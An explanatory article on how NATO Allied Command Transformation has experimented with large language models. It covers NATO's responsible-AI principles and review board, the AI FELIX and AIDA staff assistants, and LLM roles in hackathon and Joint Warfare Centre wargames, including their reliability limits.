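# NATO Allied Command Transformation's experiments with generative AI and large language models

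## Allied Command Transformation and NATO's rules for using AI

Allied Command Transformation (ACT) is one of the two strategic commands of NATO, the military alliance of 32 European and North American countries. It develops the concepts, capabilities and training that the Alliance uses to prepare for future wars. Since 2023, ACT has tried using large language models, the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) behind ChatGPT, to answer staff officers' questions from classified documents, support wargames, and write and run exercises. NATO already had rules for AI when this work began. Its member states, the Allies, agreed on six principles of responsible use in 2021. In October 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT appeared, they agreed to set up a board to put those principles into practice.

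### The command and its training centres

NATO's other strategic command, Allied Command Operations (ACO), plans and carries out all Alliance operations, according to NATO's *Allied Command Operations (ACO)*. Its headquarters, SHAPE, is in Mons, Belgium. ACT leads the development of NATO's military structures, forces, capabilities and doctrines, according to the Joint Warfare Centre. ACO will therefore eventually use much of what ACT develops.

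ACT's headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, is called HQ SACT after its commander, the Supreme Allied Commander Transformation. Admiral Pierre Vandier held that post in November 2026, when NATO (2026) reported on talks there about how the Alliance is adapting. HQ SACT directs three centres in Europe, according to JALLC's *Allied Command Transformation*. The Joint Warfare Centre (JWC) in Stavanger, Norway, designs and directs NATO's large command-post exercises, in which headquarters staffs practise responding to a scripted crisis. The Joint Force Training Centre (JFTC) in Bydgoszcz, Poland, which Allied Command Transformation says was officially established in 2004, trains headquarters at the tactical level. The third is the Joint Analysis and Lessons Learned Centre (JALLC) in Portugal.

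Ideas tend to start at Allied Command Transformation's headquarters in Norfolk and then move to its centres. For example, ACT's *AI in Audacious Training* (2026) describes how ACT conceived a project to use AI in preparing exercises, and how the JWC became responsible for carrying it out in January 2026.

### Language models and discovery experiments

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It writes its reply to a prompt one piece at a time, choosing among the continuations that its training makes probable. Developers train it further on examples and ratings of good answers so that it follows instructions. The basic procedure does not check sentences against facts. The probable continuation is usually true on subjects that the training text covers well, but on other subjects the model can write fluent sentences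 that are false. For example, if asked for a paragraph number in an obscure doctrine manual, it may give a plausible one that does not exist. Engineers call such errors hallucinations, and they are one reason ACT's AIDA assistant retrieves documents first and answers from them.

Allied Command Transformation (ACT) calls much of its work with these models "discovery experiments", which its *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines as "exploratory trials used to test new ideas in realistic settings". Such a trial can show that a model is able to draft a scenario or play an adversary. To show that it does so faster or better than people, the experimenters would also need a group working without the model and a measure of quality chosen in advance. ACT's definition requires neither, so readers can infer little about the strength of a result from the label alone.

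In the same article, ACT said that it develops all its AI applications for wargaming in line with NATO's principles. The wording of those principles determines what this commits ACT to.

### The six principles of 2021

NATO's defence ministers endorsed the Alliance's first AI strategy in October 2021, according to NATO's *Innovation and technology*. In the strategy's public summary, NATO and the Allies committed to six principles for the AI applications they develop or consider for deployment. The principles apply to every type of AI, so they cover language models, although the summary does not mention them. They do not change existing legal obligations, and they serve as a baseline for Allies, some of which already had their own principles.

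The table gives each commitment in plain words. The questions in the last column are an interpretation of how each commitment applies to language models and do not come from NATO's text.

| Principle | What NATO and the Allies commit to | The question for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | They develop and use AI in accordance with national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law where these apply. | Does the law permit both the material that staff give the model and the use they make of its answer? |
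| Responsibility and accountability | They apply appropriate judgment and care, and humans carry clear responsibility. | Which person answers for the text, and could that person realistically check it? |
| Explainability and traceability | They keep AI appropriately understandable and transparent, through review methods, sources and procedures. | Can a reader follow an answer to its source, and can a reviewer reconstruct how the model came to give it? |
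| Reliability | They give each application explicit, well-defined uses and test its safety, security and robustness in those uses throughout its life. | How often is the model wrong at this particular task, and who measured it? |
| Governability | They use AI for its intended functions, with suitable human interaction and the ability to detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. | Will staff notice when the model goes astray, and can they stop it and carry on without it? |
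| Bias mitigation | They take active steps to minimise unintended bias in applications and data. | Does the training text tilt the answers, for instance towards one country's doctrine or one picture of an adversary, and what did the developers do about it? |

Reliability is the hardest of these principles to apply. The same language model can summarise a report, draft a letter and play an enemy commander, and good performance on the first task is poor evidence of good performance on the last. To meet the principle, a project has to limit the model to a stated use and test it for that use. It has to repeat the test when the supplier changes the model, because the commitment covers the whole life of the application.

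NATO's definition of explainability requires "appropriately" understandable systems and mentions sources and review procedures. A system can go a long way towards meeting it by showing the document behind each statement, even though nobody can fully explain to a commander why a large model chose a given word. Somebody still has to check that the document supports the statement. Nguyen (2024), in *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO*, listed "Still a black box" among the main challenges for the Alliance, because it affects the trust of decision-makers, users and the public.

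In addition to the six principles, NATO made a more concrete commitment to "conduct appropriate risk and/or impact assessments prior to deploying AI capabilities". The summary also calls for security audits that stress-test systems against interference. The principles cover development as well as deployment, so they apply to experiments, but an experiment may well not require an assessment because that commitment applies to deployment.

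### The review board and its certification standard

These principles are too general to apply without more specific instructions. On 13 October 2022 NATO's defence ministers agreed to set up the Data and AI Review Board (DARB), and NATO announced that the board's first task would be a "user-friendly" certification standard for responsible AI. Each member country nominates one expert, who may come from government, universities, companies or civil society. In the board's founding text, NATO asked it to build trust, guide the adoption of responsible AI, and give Allies a forum for exchanging experience. NATO also warned there that the board must not raise "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly. The text does not mention any power to halt a project.

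The board first met on 7 February 2023 and began work on the standard, which NATO (2023) said was due by the end of that year. The standard was meant to turn the principles into "concrete checks and balances", notably for governability, traceability and reliability, and to cover data projects as well as AI. C4ISRNET reported that in late November 2023 a NATO assistant secretary general still expected the standard within weeks.

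There is no public sign that the board finished its certification standard. In May 2024, Nguyen, an adviser at NATO headquarters, presented a timeline of the Alliance's AI and data policies that included the board's creation but no certification standard. The version of NATO's innovation page dated 30 November 2026 records the start of the work in February 2023 but no completion. The only hint that the board finished is a weak one. *Artificial Intelligence and Military Operations Research* (Gustave, 2026) includes a slide on NATO's responsible AI policy that lists a "Certification Standards Framework" without a date or description. The board may have completed a standard for internal use, but outsiders would still have no published text to compare ACT's projects against.

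The founding text describes a "process standard", which in ordinary usage sets requirements for how a team plans, documents and reviews its work, and would not by itself set a maximum error rate for a chatbot. NATO's own bodies must comply with it "once issued". Meanwhile, the leaders of AI projects "periodically complete self-assessments" of their adherence to the principles, and the text does not require them to publish the results.

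About a week after President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI in 2024, the Pentagon's director for responsible AI, Matthew Johnson, said his team had developed a toolkit with NATO. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency — even allies* describes the American original as an interactive checklist that guides officials through the relevant laws, ethics and good practice. Johnson's team had mapped the NATO version to the Alliance's six principles. Unlike the Pentagon's toolkit, it is not public. Johnson hoped that countries with matching procedures could accept each other's certificates and skip repeat testing. At the time, his team was still writing a version for generative AI and language models.

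### The revised strategy of July 2024

Allied leaders endorsed a revised AI strategy at their Washington summit in July 2024, largely because of generative AI (systems that produce text, code, images or sound). In the public summary, NATO called it "vital for NATO to use these technologies, where applicable, as soon as possible". The revision did not change the six principles.

Most of the dangers the summary names come from outside NATO. It warns that disinformation and AI-enabled information operations might sway elections, divide the Alliance, demoralise its forces and lower trust in its institutions. It also mentions the weaponisation of gendered narratives and technologically facilitated gender-based violence. It says less about NATO's own use of AI, calling the safety concerns "significant, particularly for military use" and noting open questions about accountability when people and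 machines work together and about civilian products in military settings. It does not mention hallucinations, the risk most relevant to a staff officer reading a model's answer. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) found the Alliance "relatively optimistic" about the technology and pointed out that NATO had released only a summary of the strategy.

The revision goes further on testing than its predecessor. NATO set a goal of building the main elements of an Alliance-wide system for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. The system is to draw on the test centres of DIANA, NATO's accelerator for defence start-ups, which had 182 centres in 28 countries by March 2024. Allied facilities "need to be able to determine" whether an application is safe and consistent with the principles, under varied technical and operational conditions. This requires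 the capacity to test, but the summary sets no pass mark and does not oblige a given project to send its model to a test centre before staff use it. Recommended practices for certification are also still listed as work to be developed, half a year after the board's standard was due.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Both AI strategies remain in force, and the DARB is still NATO's focal point for responsible AI. Newer related documents focus on faster adoption. At the Hague summit in June 2025, Allied leaders endorsed a plan to bring new technology into their armed forces within 24 months.

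The Alliance Digital Strategy of January 2026 directs NATO's digital services to promote and accelerate the wide use of AI "with consideration for" the principles of responsible use (NATO, 2026). The 2021 commitment was to act "in accordance with" them. The new wording is weaker, although one phrase in a broader strategy does not cancel the earlier commitment, and the strategy binds NATO's own bodies, including ACT. The strategy's indicators of progress include gains in effectiveness from AI, but none measures adherence to the principles. The strategy does, however, require training for staff in working with AI systems responsibly.

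American policy has also changed. The Estonian think tank ICDS (2026) argues that the second Trump administration "cast aside many of the concerns" behind NATO's AI strategy as it competes with China. This matters for NATO's rules because the Pentagon helped write NATO's toolkit and European Allies had assumed that American systems would follow the shared principles.

### ACT's part in governing AI

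ACT helps run the DARB, the board whose guidance it is supposed to follow. ACT reported that in April 2025 it co-chaired the board with NATO's Assistant Secretary General for Innovation, Hybrid and Cyber. NATO has since changed the titles at that level. The Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) quotes an Assistant Secretary General for Cyber and Digital Transformation, but it is unclear whether the holder of that title now co-chairs the board. ACT's seat is justified because a board without practitioners could write rules that are unworkable. But combined with self-assessment, the arrangement leaves little independent scrutiny of ACT's experiments, at least in public.

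ACT also has an AI Champion, a post that Major General Olivier Pernaudet held in June 2026. In Allied Command Transformation's *From Civilian Science to Operational Impact* (2026), he emphasised moving AI "quickly from concept to capability" and said that it should "enhance human judgment, not replace it". The article, about a model for analysing Russian troop movements that its creator first built to study endangered birds, mentions a technical adviser to the Champion but does not list the Champion's duties, so the post looks more like sponsorship than supervision. Member countries' chiefs of defence nominate separate national Digital Transformation and Interoperability Champions to align national work with NATO's, according to Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Transformation Champions Align Efforts to Accelerate Digital Transformation and Improve Interoperability* (2026).

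### Staff use of ChatGPT and similar tools

Neither NATO nor ACT appears to have published a policy on whether staff may use ChatGPT or similar tools at work, though an internal one may exist. Some Allies are more open about theirs. In Canada, the Department of National Defence's *Artificial Intelligence at your fingertips* (2025) tells personnel that Microsoft's Copilot is the approved tool, for unclassified data only, and that public tools such as ChatGPT are not secure for defence work. It gives the example of a captain who has a chatbot polish her text and weeks later finds strikingly similar details in a journalist's article. According to Breaking Defense, US defence and intelligence agencies had also discouraged the use of public chatbots for work by mid-2024, citing hallucinations, deliberately poisoned data and developers who collect users' input.

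NATO staff have to rely on the general rules instead. The six principles apply to chatbots as to any other AI application, and the leaders of AI projects must complete periodic self-assessments. Security accreditation is a firmer barrier. The Joint Warfare Centre reported in August 2026 that the NATO Security Accreditation Board had to approve the NATO Maven Smart System, ACO's AI-enabled command-and-control platform, before ACO could use it for all its work on NATO's classified network. Public chatbots have no such approval, which should keep classified text out of them regardless of the policy on AI. Accreditation protects information but does not test whether a model's answers are true. ACT relies partly on its staff to judge that, and it runs a recurring course for them on what language models do and how to use them responsibly.

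## Language-model assistants for staff work and analysis

ACT's question-answering assistant, AIDA (Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant), grew out of AI FELIX, an older program that sorts incoming correspondence. At first, AI FELIX classified documents and suggested who should read them, without using generative AI. ACT has published more figures about AI FELIX than about AIDA, and most of them concern speed.

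### Sorting correspondence with AI FELIX

All formal correspondence reaches HQ SACT through the Command Read Board. ACT staff members Simon Purton and Arnau Pons described how it used to work in *NATO's First Machine-Learning Tool* (2024), an interview in the JWC's magazine, The Three Swords. Two people read every incoming document, uploaded it to the headquarters' document store, filled in its metadata (such as title, author, classification and keywords) and checked whether anyone needed to act on it. They handled 100 to 200 documents a day, and about 40 people had the same job across NATO's command structure.

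Purton could not interest ACT's leadership in an AI experiment, so he entered the idea in an internal innovation contest and won. By the end of 2019 the program was sorting incoming correspondence and staff were reviewing its recommendations. Its developers had modelled NATO's written directives on correspondence, then trained the program on about 20,000 incoming items because staff sometimes made judgements that the directives did not cover. Running the program over the whole archive also improved ordinary searches, which depend on metadata.

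Pons said that AI FELIX cut the time spent on daily correspondence by 80%. An early fact sheet, NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Artificial Intelligence Front End Learning Information Execution (AI FELIX)*, gives an average of 27 seconds per document, against 5 to 10 minutes for a person, which implies a larger saving of 91 to 95.5%. CGI, the IT company that began turning the prototype into a NATO-wide service in 2023, uses the same numbers. They probably come from ACT's original experiment rather than from measurements of the system CGI installed.

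ACT has not explained the difference between the 27-second and 80% figures. The 27 seconds may cover only the computer's processing, while the 80% may include the time a person spends reviewing the result. An 80% saving on a five-minute task leaves 60 seconds, which would allow 33 seconds for review. The upper estimate of ten minutes also looks too high for an average, because 200 documents would then take 33 hours, too much for two people to do in a day.

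There is less evidence on accuracy. Pons said in 2024 that the team had compared the program with people and found it "no worse" at judging what a document is and who should read it. In April 2025 Allied Command Transformation (ACT) made the stronger claim that AI FELIX outperforms humans in classifying documents. ACT has published no error rate or sample size for either statement. Even routine filing errors matter, because a letter sent to the wrong office can leave a task undone.

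AI FELIX has since gained functions that may be generative. According to CGI, the Command Read Board module now also writes summaries, although the company does not say what type of model it uses. CGI was due to add two more modules by the end of 2024. One tracks tasks and predicts which are at risk, and the other, also called FELIX, points users to relevant documents, courses and colleagues.

### The Knowledge Universe

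After automating the mail, the team used AI to put the headquarters' shared files into one database, which Purton calls the "Knowledge Universe". By 2024 it held around 600,000 items, including documents, tasks and people. Each person's entry draws on their job description and any interests and skills they add. The software places similar items close together, so one search can return a report, an expert on its subject and a related task.

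ACT has not said how it calculates resemblance. The usual method is an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers (a vector) in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. For a question with vector q and a document with vector d, a common measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. This lets a search for "bridge demolition" find a file about destroying river crossings that contains neither word.

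The Knowledge Universe also recommends items without a search. It keeps a model of each user's interests, alerts the user to new files that fit them, and adjusts when the user reads and likes a suggestion. Pons compared it to Netflix. AIDA added the ability to write text, which these recommendations don't require.

### How AIDA answers a question

AIDA uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a method that first finds relevant documents and then has a language model answer from them. It runs on NATO's classified network and draws on hundreds of thousands of documents at different classification levels. ACT has not published its design in detail, but systems of this kind generally work as follows:

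1. The user types a question in ordinary language, and the software turns it into a vector.
2. The software compares that vector with those of stored passages, leaves out any passage the user has no right to see, and picks the closest few.
3. It sends the question and the chosen passages to the language model, with an instruction to answer from them.
4. The model writes an answer and cites the passages it used, so that the user can open the originals.

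The access check has to come before the third step, because once a secret passage is in the model's input, no instruction can fully guarantee that its content will stay out of the answer. Purton said that AI FELIX "cannot show you something to which you shouldn't have access" and likened this to a law of physics. He was speaking about AI FELIX in general, and his remark probably also applies to AIDA, which Pons counts as part of the same suite, but ACT has not described how AIDA enforces the rule.

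In an invented example, an officer asks how many days before an exercise a headquarters must request interpreters. The store holds a 2022 directive that sets the deadline at 60 days and a 2025 amendment that changes it to 90. If the search finds the amendment, AIDA answers "90 days" and cites the right paragraph. The officer opens the paragraph, sees the number and can rely on it.

Suppose the 2022 directive uses almost the same words as the question. It gets a similarity score of 0.88, while the amendment, which mentions only "language support", gets 0.79 and is not retrieved. AIDA answers "60 days". The cited paragraph does contain that figure, but it is out of date. An officer who checked the source would not notice the mistake unless they already suspected that a newer rule existed.

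The model can also misstate a document that the search correctly found. For example, it might read the 2025 amendment and answer that the deadline is 90 days and that headquarters must reject late requests, when the cited paragraph only requires the chief of staff to approve them. The officer can catch this error by reading the paragraph, but someone in a hurry may see a precise reference and not open it.

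Pons said that AIDA's citations ensure traceability and reduce the risk of hallucinations. Both claims are reasonable. A model given the right passage is less likely to invent information. But he gave no figures in the interview for how often AIDA finds the right passage or how often its citations support its answers.

Questions that call for judgement are harder still. Air University's *Trustworthy Integration of Large Language Models* summarises a 2025 thesis by Andrew Keith, who asked ChatGPT and DeepSeek to categorise the political objectives of past wars. ChatGPT agreed with a human research team in 60% of cases and DeepSeek in 53%. These results do not predict AIDA's error rate, because the task differs from looking up a deadline. However, they suggest that good results on factual questions would not justify trusting AIDA's assessment of an adversary's aims.

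### Open models on a closed network

For AIDA, ACT chose open models, which an organisation can download and run on its own computers. Pons's main reason was confidentiality, because defence organisations can run such models in "secure enclaves" that keep information private. Using a commercial model that works only over the internet would mean sending both the question and the retrieved passages outside the network. Pons also expected models to converge in quality, because developers train them mostly on the same public data, and expected open models to catch up with the rest. If so, ACT would lose little by avoiding commercial services.

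Running its own model also lets ACT decide when the model changes, and therefore when it has to repeat its tests. It can keep a tested version in place until it has tested the next one. However, staff may work with an older model for a long time, and ACT has to install improvements itself.

The project team also had to convince the people who approve systems for classified networks. Pons's talk *NATO* (2024), given at a conference in San Francisco, covered "trust-building with security accreditors" among the project's lessons.

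### Users and planned agents

Published user numbers for these tools mix actual with expected use, and they are for AI FELIX or the Knowledge Universe, not AIDA specifically.

| Figure | What it measures | Status |
|---|---|---|
| About 600 users | People whose interests the Knowledge Universe was tracking in 2024, according to The Three Swords | Actual |
| Over 15,000 staff | Purton's expectation for AI FELIX by the end of 2024 | Planned |
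| 27 locations | Sites where CGI had installed the Command Read Board module by autumn 2024 | Actual |
| Over 20,000 users | The expectation for AI FELIX that Allied Command Transformation published in April 2025 | Planned |
| Up to 30,000 users | The number that CGI says the system could support | Capacity |

A later, undated page, CGI's *Accelerating secure decision-making and collaboration across NATO with AI*, confirms that AI FELIX operates at 27 locations but still describes the 30,000 users as capacity. It does not mention AIDA. In April 2025, ACT described AIDA as operating on the classified network, but it seems to have published nothing about AIDA's status since. As of late 2026, it is unclear whether AIDA has become a standard tool, remained a trial or been replaced.

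The same uncertainty applies to AI agents, language models that can use other programs and carry out tasks in several steps. In 2024 Pons called them the next step for AIDA. They would produce PowerPoint presentations, fill in document templates and query internal databases. Later, each staff officer would lead a team of agents. One would research a topic, another would draft a presentation, and others would check its facts and challenge its conclusions. The agents would also email colleagues for comments and revise the draft in response before the officer's final review. In April 2025 ACT still listed such teams among future capabilities, and it has not since announced that it built them.

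Agents that check each other's work might not solve the problem of the outdated directive. If the fact-checking agent searched the same database in the same way, it could find the 2022 rule again and confirm the wrong answer. An officer who saw only the finished presentation would also be further from the original source than one who had asked AIDA directly.

### Tools for doctrine, lessons learned and early warning

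AI CLAIRE helps the people who maintain NATO's standards and doctrine. Their working groups lack the time to follow every change that might affect a document, according to NATO Innovation Hub's *AI CLAIRE*. The tool searches vetted, unclassified sources by meaning and alerts users when new information appears on a subject they follow. As described, it finds texts but does not write them, so it is closer to the Knowledge Universe than to AIDA. The Hub lists its status as "On production", while ACT called it an "emerging capability" in 2025, and the two expand the acronym differently.

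The Hub names the JALLC, ACT's lessons-learned centre, as AI CLAIRE's client. The JALLC manages the portal where NATO collects lessons from operations and exercises. These lessons form a large body of text that would suit a language model. A peer-reviewed workshop paper by Eden, Eaton and Lange, with contributors from the JALLC and the JWC, examined AI and labelling by human experts in the handling of lessons learned. Its keywords do not include language models. The JALLC may be using such models internally, but it does not appear to have published results.

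The more ambitious Political-Military Assisted Decision Making project aims to warn NATO of threats early. ACT designed it to run around the clock, taking in data from open sources and older command systems. Software extracts information from this material and compares it with an ontology, a formal map of the concepts that matter to the Alliance and the relations between them. A reasoning program then draws conclusions that follow logically from the map. In an invented example, the ontology classes field hospitals as medical units and new medical units near a border as a sign of preparation for war. A report of a new field hospital near a border would then produce a warning.

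This kind of logical reasoning, which is not generative, always draws the same conclusions from the same facts and rules, and an analyst can trace each conclusion back step by step. The software can still misread a report, and the mistake can spread because the system adds its conclusions to its knowledge base and reasons from them again. ACT's design includes ways to validate the knowledge base and "intelligent agents" that look for gaps in it. ACT has not said whether language models read the reports or power the agents, and it has reported no results.

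ACT's recurring course on language models is also meant to build staff's confidence in using them. A cross-directorate Data Science and AI team plays a key role in developing ACT's AI training. Without confidence, staff might ignore the models, but the interpreter example shows that they also need to know when a correct-looking citation is not enough. ACT has not published how many people completed the training or whether they became better at spotting errors.

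### Limits set by security rules

AIDA can only answer from documents that reach its network and that the user is allowed to read. If an Ally does not release a report to the others, the assistant will answer without it, and the user may be unable to tell that anything is missing. Two officers with different access rights can also get different answers to the same question, which makes it harder for one to check the other's work.

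In November 2026 two Russian state outlets reported that ACT's commander, Admiral Vandier, had blamed outdated security policies for holding back NATO's use of AI, because they limit how Allies share classified information. Sputnik's *NATO's Military AI Hindered by Outdated Security Rules* (2026) and ПРАЙМ's *СМИ* (2026) both relied on another publication, Rapporteur. Neither quotes Vandier directly, and the sentence ПРАЙМ puts in quotation marks is Rapporteur's wording, so the reports are weak evidence of exactly what he said.

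The complaint is plausible, however, because another NATO official made a similar one in public. In May 2026, Major General Paul Lynch, NATO's deputy assistant secretary general for intelligence, called for new rules on data use, classification and release (Defense News, *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says*, 2026). He was speaking about commercial intelligence, which he said the Allies share mostly through exceptions and workarounds. He argued that AI makes sharing more complicated because recipients also need to know whose model produced the intelligence, and the training data and assumptions behind it (Breaking Defense, *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel*, 2026).

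Looser rules would give AIDA more documents to draw on, but they would also make a mistake in its access controls more harmful. They would not by themselves make its answers more accurate, because the added documents could include more outdated directives that resemble the question.

### AIDA and the principles of responsible use

AIDA comes closer to meeting NATO's principle of explainability and traceability than the other five. Its citations let a reader trace an answer to a source, which a chatbot answering from its training data alone cannot reliably offer. They also help with accountability, because the officer who signs a paper can check its claims. However, citations do not show whether the search missed a better document.

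An assistant's reliability has to be tested for a defined use, and ACT does not appear to have published an accuracy test of AIDA. A basic test would use a few hundred real staff questions with known answers and measure how often AIDA finds the right passage, answers correctly, cites a passage that supports the answer, and reports when it has found nothing. Comparing officers using AIDA with officers using ordinary search on the same questions could show whether the assistant saves time once checking is included. A research group under NATO's Science and Technology Organization (NATO STO) plans a repeatable framework for comparing language models in military use. This work is separate from ACT's but could provide a common method for such tests.

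## Language models in wargames

In a wargame, people make decisions in a simulated conflict and see the consequences. Blue players usually represent the Alliance and red players its adversary. A control team runs the game and adjudicates, which means deciding the result of each move by rules or judgement. All of this takes a lot of expert time. ACT hoped that language models would make scenarios more realistic, give both sides feedback during play and reduce the cost, according to its *TIDE Hackathon Spotlight* (2024).

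A model can do at least five different jobs in a wargame, and a mistake matters more in some than in others.

| Job | What the model does | What a mistake can do |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the scenario | Drafts the setting, events and possible moves before play | Little, if designers catch it before anyone plays |
| Explaining the rules | Answers players' questions about how the game works | Players plan around a rule that does not exist |
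| Advising players | Summarises the situation and suggests options | Players follow bad advice or stop looking for their own ideas |
| Playing a side | Chooses moves for red or blue | Players learn to beat an opponent that no real state resembles |
| Adjudicating | Decides what each move achieves | Every later move builds on a wrong result |

The evidence so far is better for writing and explaining than for playing a side or adjudicating.

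### The TIDE Hackathons

ACT's first public trial of language models in wargames took place at its annual TIDE Hackathon, a programming competition in which teams of two to four have a few days to build software for a NATO problem. Thirty-two teams came to the February 2024 event in Amsterdam, where one of the three challenges was to build a wargame simulator that used language models.

A Ukrainian team, Valkyrie 2, won that challenge with a simulator that writes scenarios, analyses the blue team's decisions and generates the red team's responses. Human experts can step in and change the results, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *2024 TIDE Hackathon Spotlight* (2024). The developers hoped NATO would find the simulator easy to use, but acknowledged it needed more work. ACT wrote that the simulator could "revolutionize" how militaries train, but published no test of whether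 the red team's moves were realistic. It also said it would develop the hackathon's solutions further, but does not appear to have announced a later version of this one.

The next two hackathons had less to do with wargames. In Dunkirk in 2025, a team called GGITs won a challenge on video generation with a tool that turns a written prompt into a video within minutes and lets the user revise individual sections. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO's TIDE Hackathon 2025* (2025) calls it especially useful for developing wargames quickly, presumably because designers often want news clips to make a scenario feel real. Thirty-three teams from 15 countries competed in Reykjavik in 2026, according to ArmyInform's *Ukrainian Team Wins International NATO Hackathon* (2026). Ukrainian officers won with an operational tool that uses several AI agents to combine intelligence data for commanders.

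### The German prototype

The most detailed account of a wargame from these hackathons is *Leveraging Large Language Models for Enhanced Wargaming in Multi-Domain Operations*, by Weller, Meltschack and Schwindling of the German armed forces' planning office. It describes a prototype that they began at the 2024 event. They were probably the German team The Office, which NATO Allied Command Transformation's *TIDE Hackathon Concludes in Amsterdam* (2024) lists as runner-up in the wargaming challenge without naming its members. The paper does not give their team's name.

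In their game, one human player defends the Baltic states against an aggressor for ten rounds. Each side can take three actions a round by playing cards, which are military, cyber-hybrid or political-economic. The cards change four scores:

- **Escalation** measures the tension between the two sides. Deploying troops near the border raises it and diplomacy lowers it.
- **Morale** reflects public opinion and determines how well political and economic actions work.
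- **Communication** determines how well a side can coordinate its troops, and therefore how hard its military actions hit. Cyberattacks lower it, and backup channels raise it.
- **Resources** pay for actions.

The aggressor can use a military card to attack one of seven strategic locations, and the software then simulates a battle. To win, the defender must keep morale and communication above 30%, keep resources above zero and hold at least four locations. If the defender fails, or if escalation reaches ten, both sides lose.

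The team used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for several tasks, accessing it through NATO's own software development platform. They also tried GPT-4, but found the older model more consistent and less restricted on military questions.

Before play, the model wrote new cards from existing examples. When the developers asked for cards based on real hybrid attacks, it produced one about the 2015 cyberattack on the German parliament. The card reduced the victim's morale points. The developers reviewed each card and adjusted its values so that no card was too strong. Weller and colleagues concluded that using the model this way was feasible and added value, although new maps took many more attempts than cards.

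During play, the model also acted as a journalist. The player did not see the aggressor's cards, only short news articles that hinted at what had happened. This imitates real hybrid attacks, where the public may learn of a power cut long before anyone knows who caused it. As an adviser, the model answered questions in a chat window and could draw on documents such as NATO's handbook on assessing operations. It also explained the rules, which the team thought sensible because players often hesitate to ask a human the same question twice, but the team could not be sure that the model had understood the rules.

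The model performed worst as the opponent. Each round it received the rules, the scores and the player's latest cards, then chose three cards and justified each choice. Its play was simplistic, and it often favoured military and aggressive moves even when the situation or its instructions called for something more defensive. At first it also sometimes returned its answer in a format the game software could not use, so the team had to add error handling.

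Weller and colleagues warn that the game's design may have caused some of the aggression. Under the rules they describe, the aggressor can take a location only by playing a military card. The game ends either in a win for the defender or in a loss for both, so the aggressor gains little from restraint.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because GPT-3.5 Turbo is several generations old and newer models can produce structured output far more dependably. The team also reported no error rates and checked the content of the model's answers by hand. It recommended using language models in supporting roles, and not for functions that decide the game.

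### Strategic wargames at HQ SACT

Allied Command Transformation reported in April 2025 that its discovery experiments had used AI to write detailed scenarios, simulate red and blue strategies in strategic-level games, help players with difficult decisions and assess the situation during play. It said the experiments had shown that AI can help with these tasks, but it did not say how often the help was good.

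In Sentinel Vanguard 2044, a wargame from this period, over 70 participants explored what forces NATO might need against a near-peer adversary. Human players led the game, while AI tools simulated friendly and enemy actions and evaluated the players' choices. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Sentinel Vanguard 2044* (2024) says that this made the simulations "more accurate and nuanced", but it does not compare the game with one played without the tools or specify whether the tools were language models.

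A talk by HQ SACT at ITEC, a military training conference, covered scenario development and lessons from using language models to support human players and adjudicators, according to ITEC's outline, *Artificial Intelligence integration into strategic wargames in NATO HQ SACT* (2025). ACT does not appear to have published those lessons, so it is unclear whether adjudicators accepted, corrected or ignored the models' suggestions.

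### Frontlines of Rasputitsa and the problem of adjudication

The JWC has published more specific findings. On 28 November 2025 it held its first AI-enabled wargame experiment, Frontlines of Rasputitsa, named after the muddy season in Russia and Ukraine. The aim was to find out whether people and AI can work together in a military wargame. NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes three phases:

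1. The AI played a complete game on its own. It told a coherent story but made critical procedural errors.
2. People played with the AI's help. It was good at teaching the game but inaccurate in carrying out moves.
3. The centre repeated the cooperative game after giving the AI the rules in a structured format. It followed the rules significantly better, and its rulings were clearer.

The first result fits the way language models work. A story only has to be plausible, but a game also requires the model to keep track of where every unit is, how much fuel it has and which rule applies. If a model's account of a tank battle is fluent, readers may not notice that one of the battalions was destroyed two turns earlier.

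The JWC has not published its rules, but an invented example shows why structuring them could help. A rulebook might state that vehicles "usually move at half speed in mud, although engineers can help". A model could interpret that differently each time. A structured version would list the terrain (mud), the normal movement (four spaces), the reduced movement (two) and the exception (three with engineers). The system could also require the model to fill in a form with the unit, its starting point, its destination and the number of the rule it applied. Ordinary software could then reject an impossible move, and a human adjudicator could look up the rule.

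This is the most useful finding from ACT's wargame trials because other designers can act on it. But the JWC gave no error counts and did not name the model, and no fuller report seems to be public. By the third phase, participants had also played one cooperative game, so some of the improvement may have come from practice in instructing the model.

A later experiment outside NATO supports part of the finding with numbers. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, tested AI adjudicators on 378 scripted player actions from nine games. For each action, the adjudicator set a target number and a 20-sided die decided whether the action succeeded. Epstein kept the die rolls fixed, so any change in the outcome came from the adjudicator. For example, a roll of 12 succeeds if the adjudicator sets the target at 11 but fails if the target is 14.

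Rerunning the same AI judge changed 3 to 6% of outcomes when it could only adjust a number from a rulebook, and 14 to 16% when it set the number freely. In a set of 378 actions, that is roughly 11 to 23 changed outcomes versus 53 to 60. Epstein used Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are much newer than the German team's models, so newer models still have this problem.

A panel of four AI judges did not solve the problem either. It reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the total number of successes changed by only eight because most of the reversals cancelled each other out. A wargame report that gave only overall success rates would hide most of these disagreements. The spread of the judges' ratings also did not show which rulings were fragile.

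Epstein measured consistency rather than correctness, and a judge can apply a bad rule consistently. The experiment also varied how much freedom the judge had, whereas the JWC varied the format of the rules, but both results favour tying an AI adjudicator closely to written rules. Strict rules make adjudication less flexible, which is why by the 1870s many umpires of the Prussian Kriegsspiel, an early military wargame, had replaced its tables and dice with their own judgement. More recently, War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, reports that a few of the college's seminars used language models to speed up adjudication in a simpler game because the rigid rules of earlier games had overwhelmed students and instructors.

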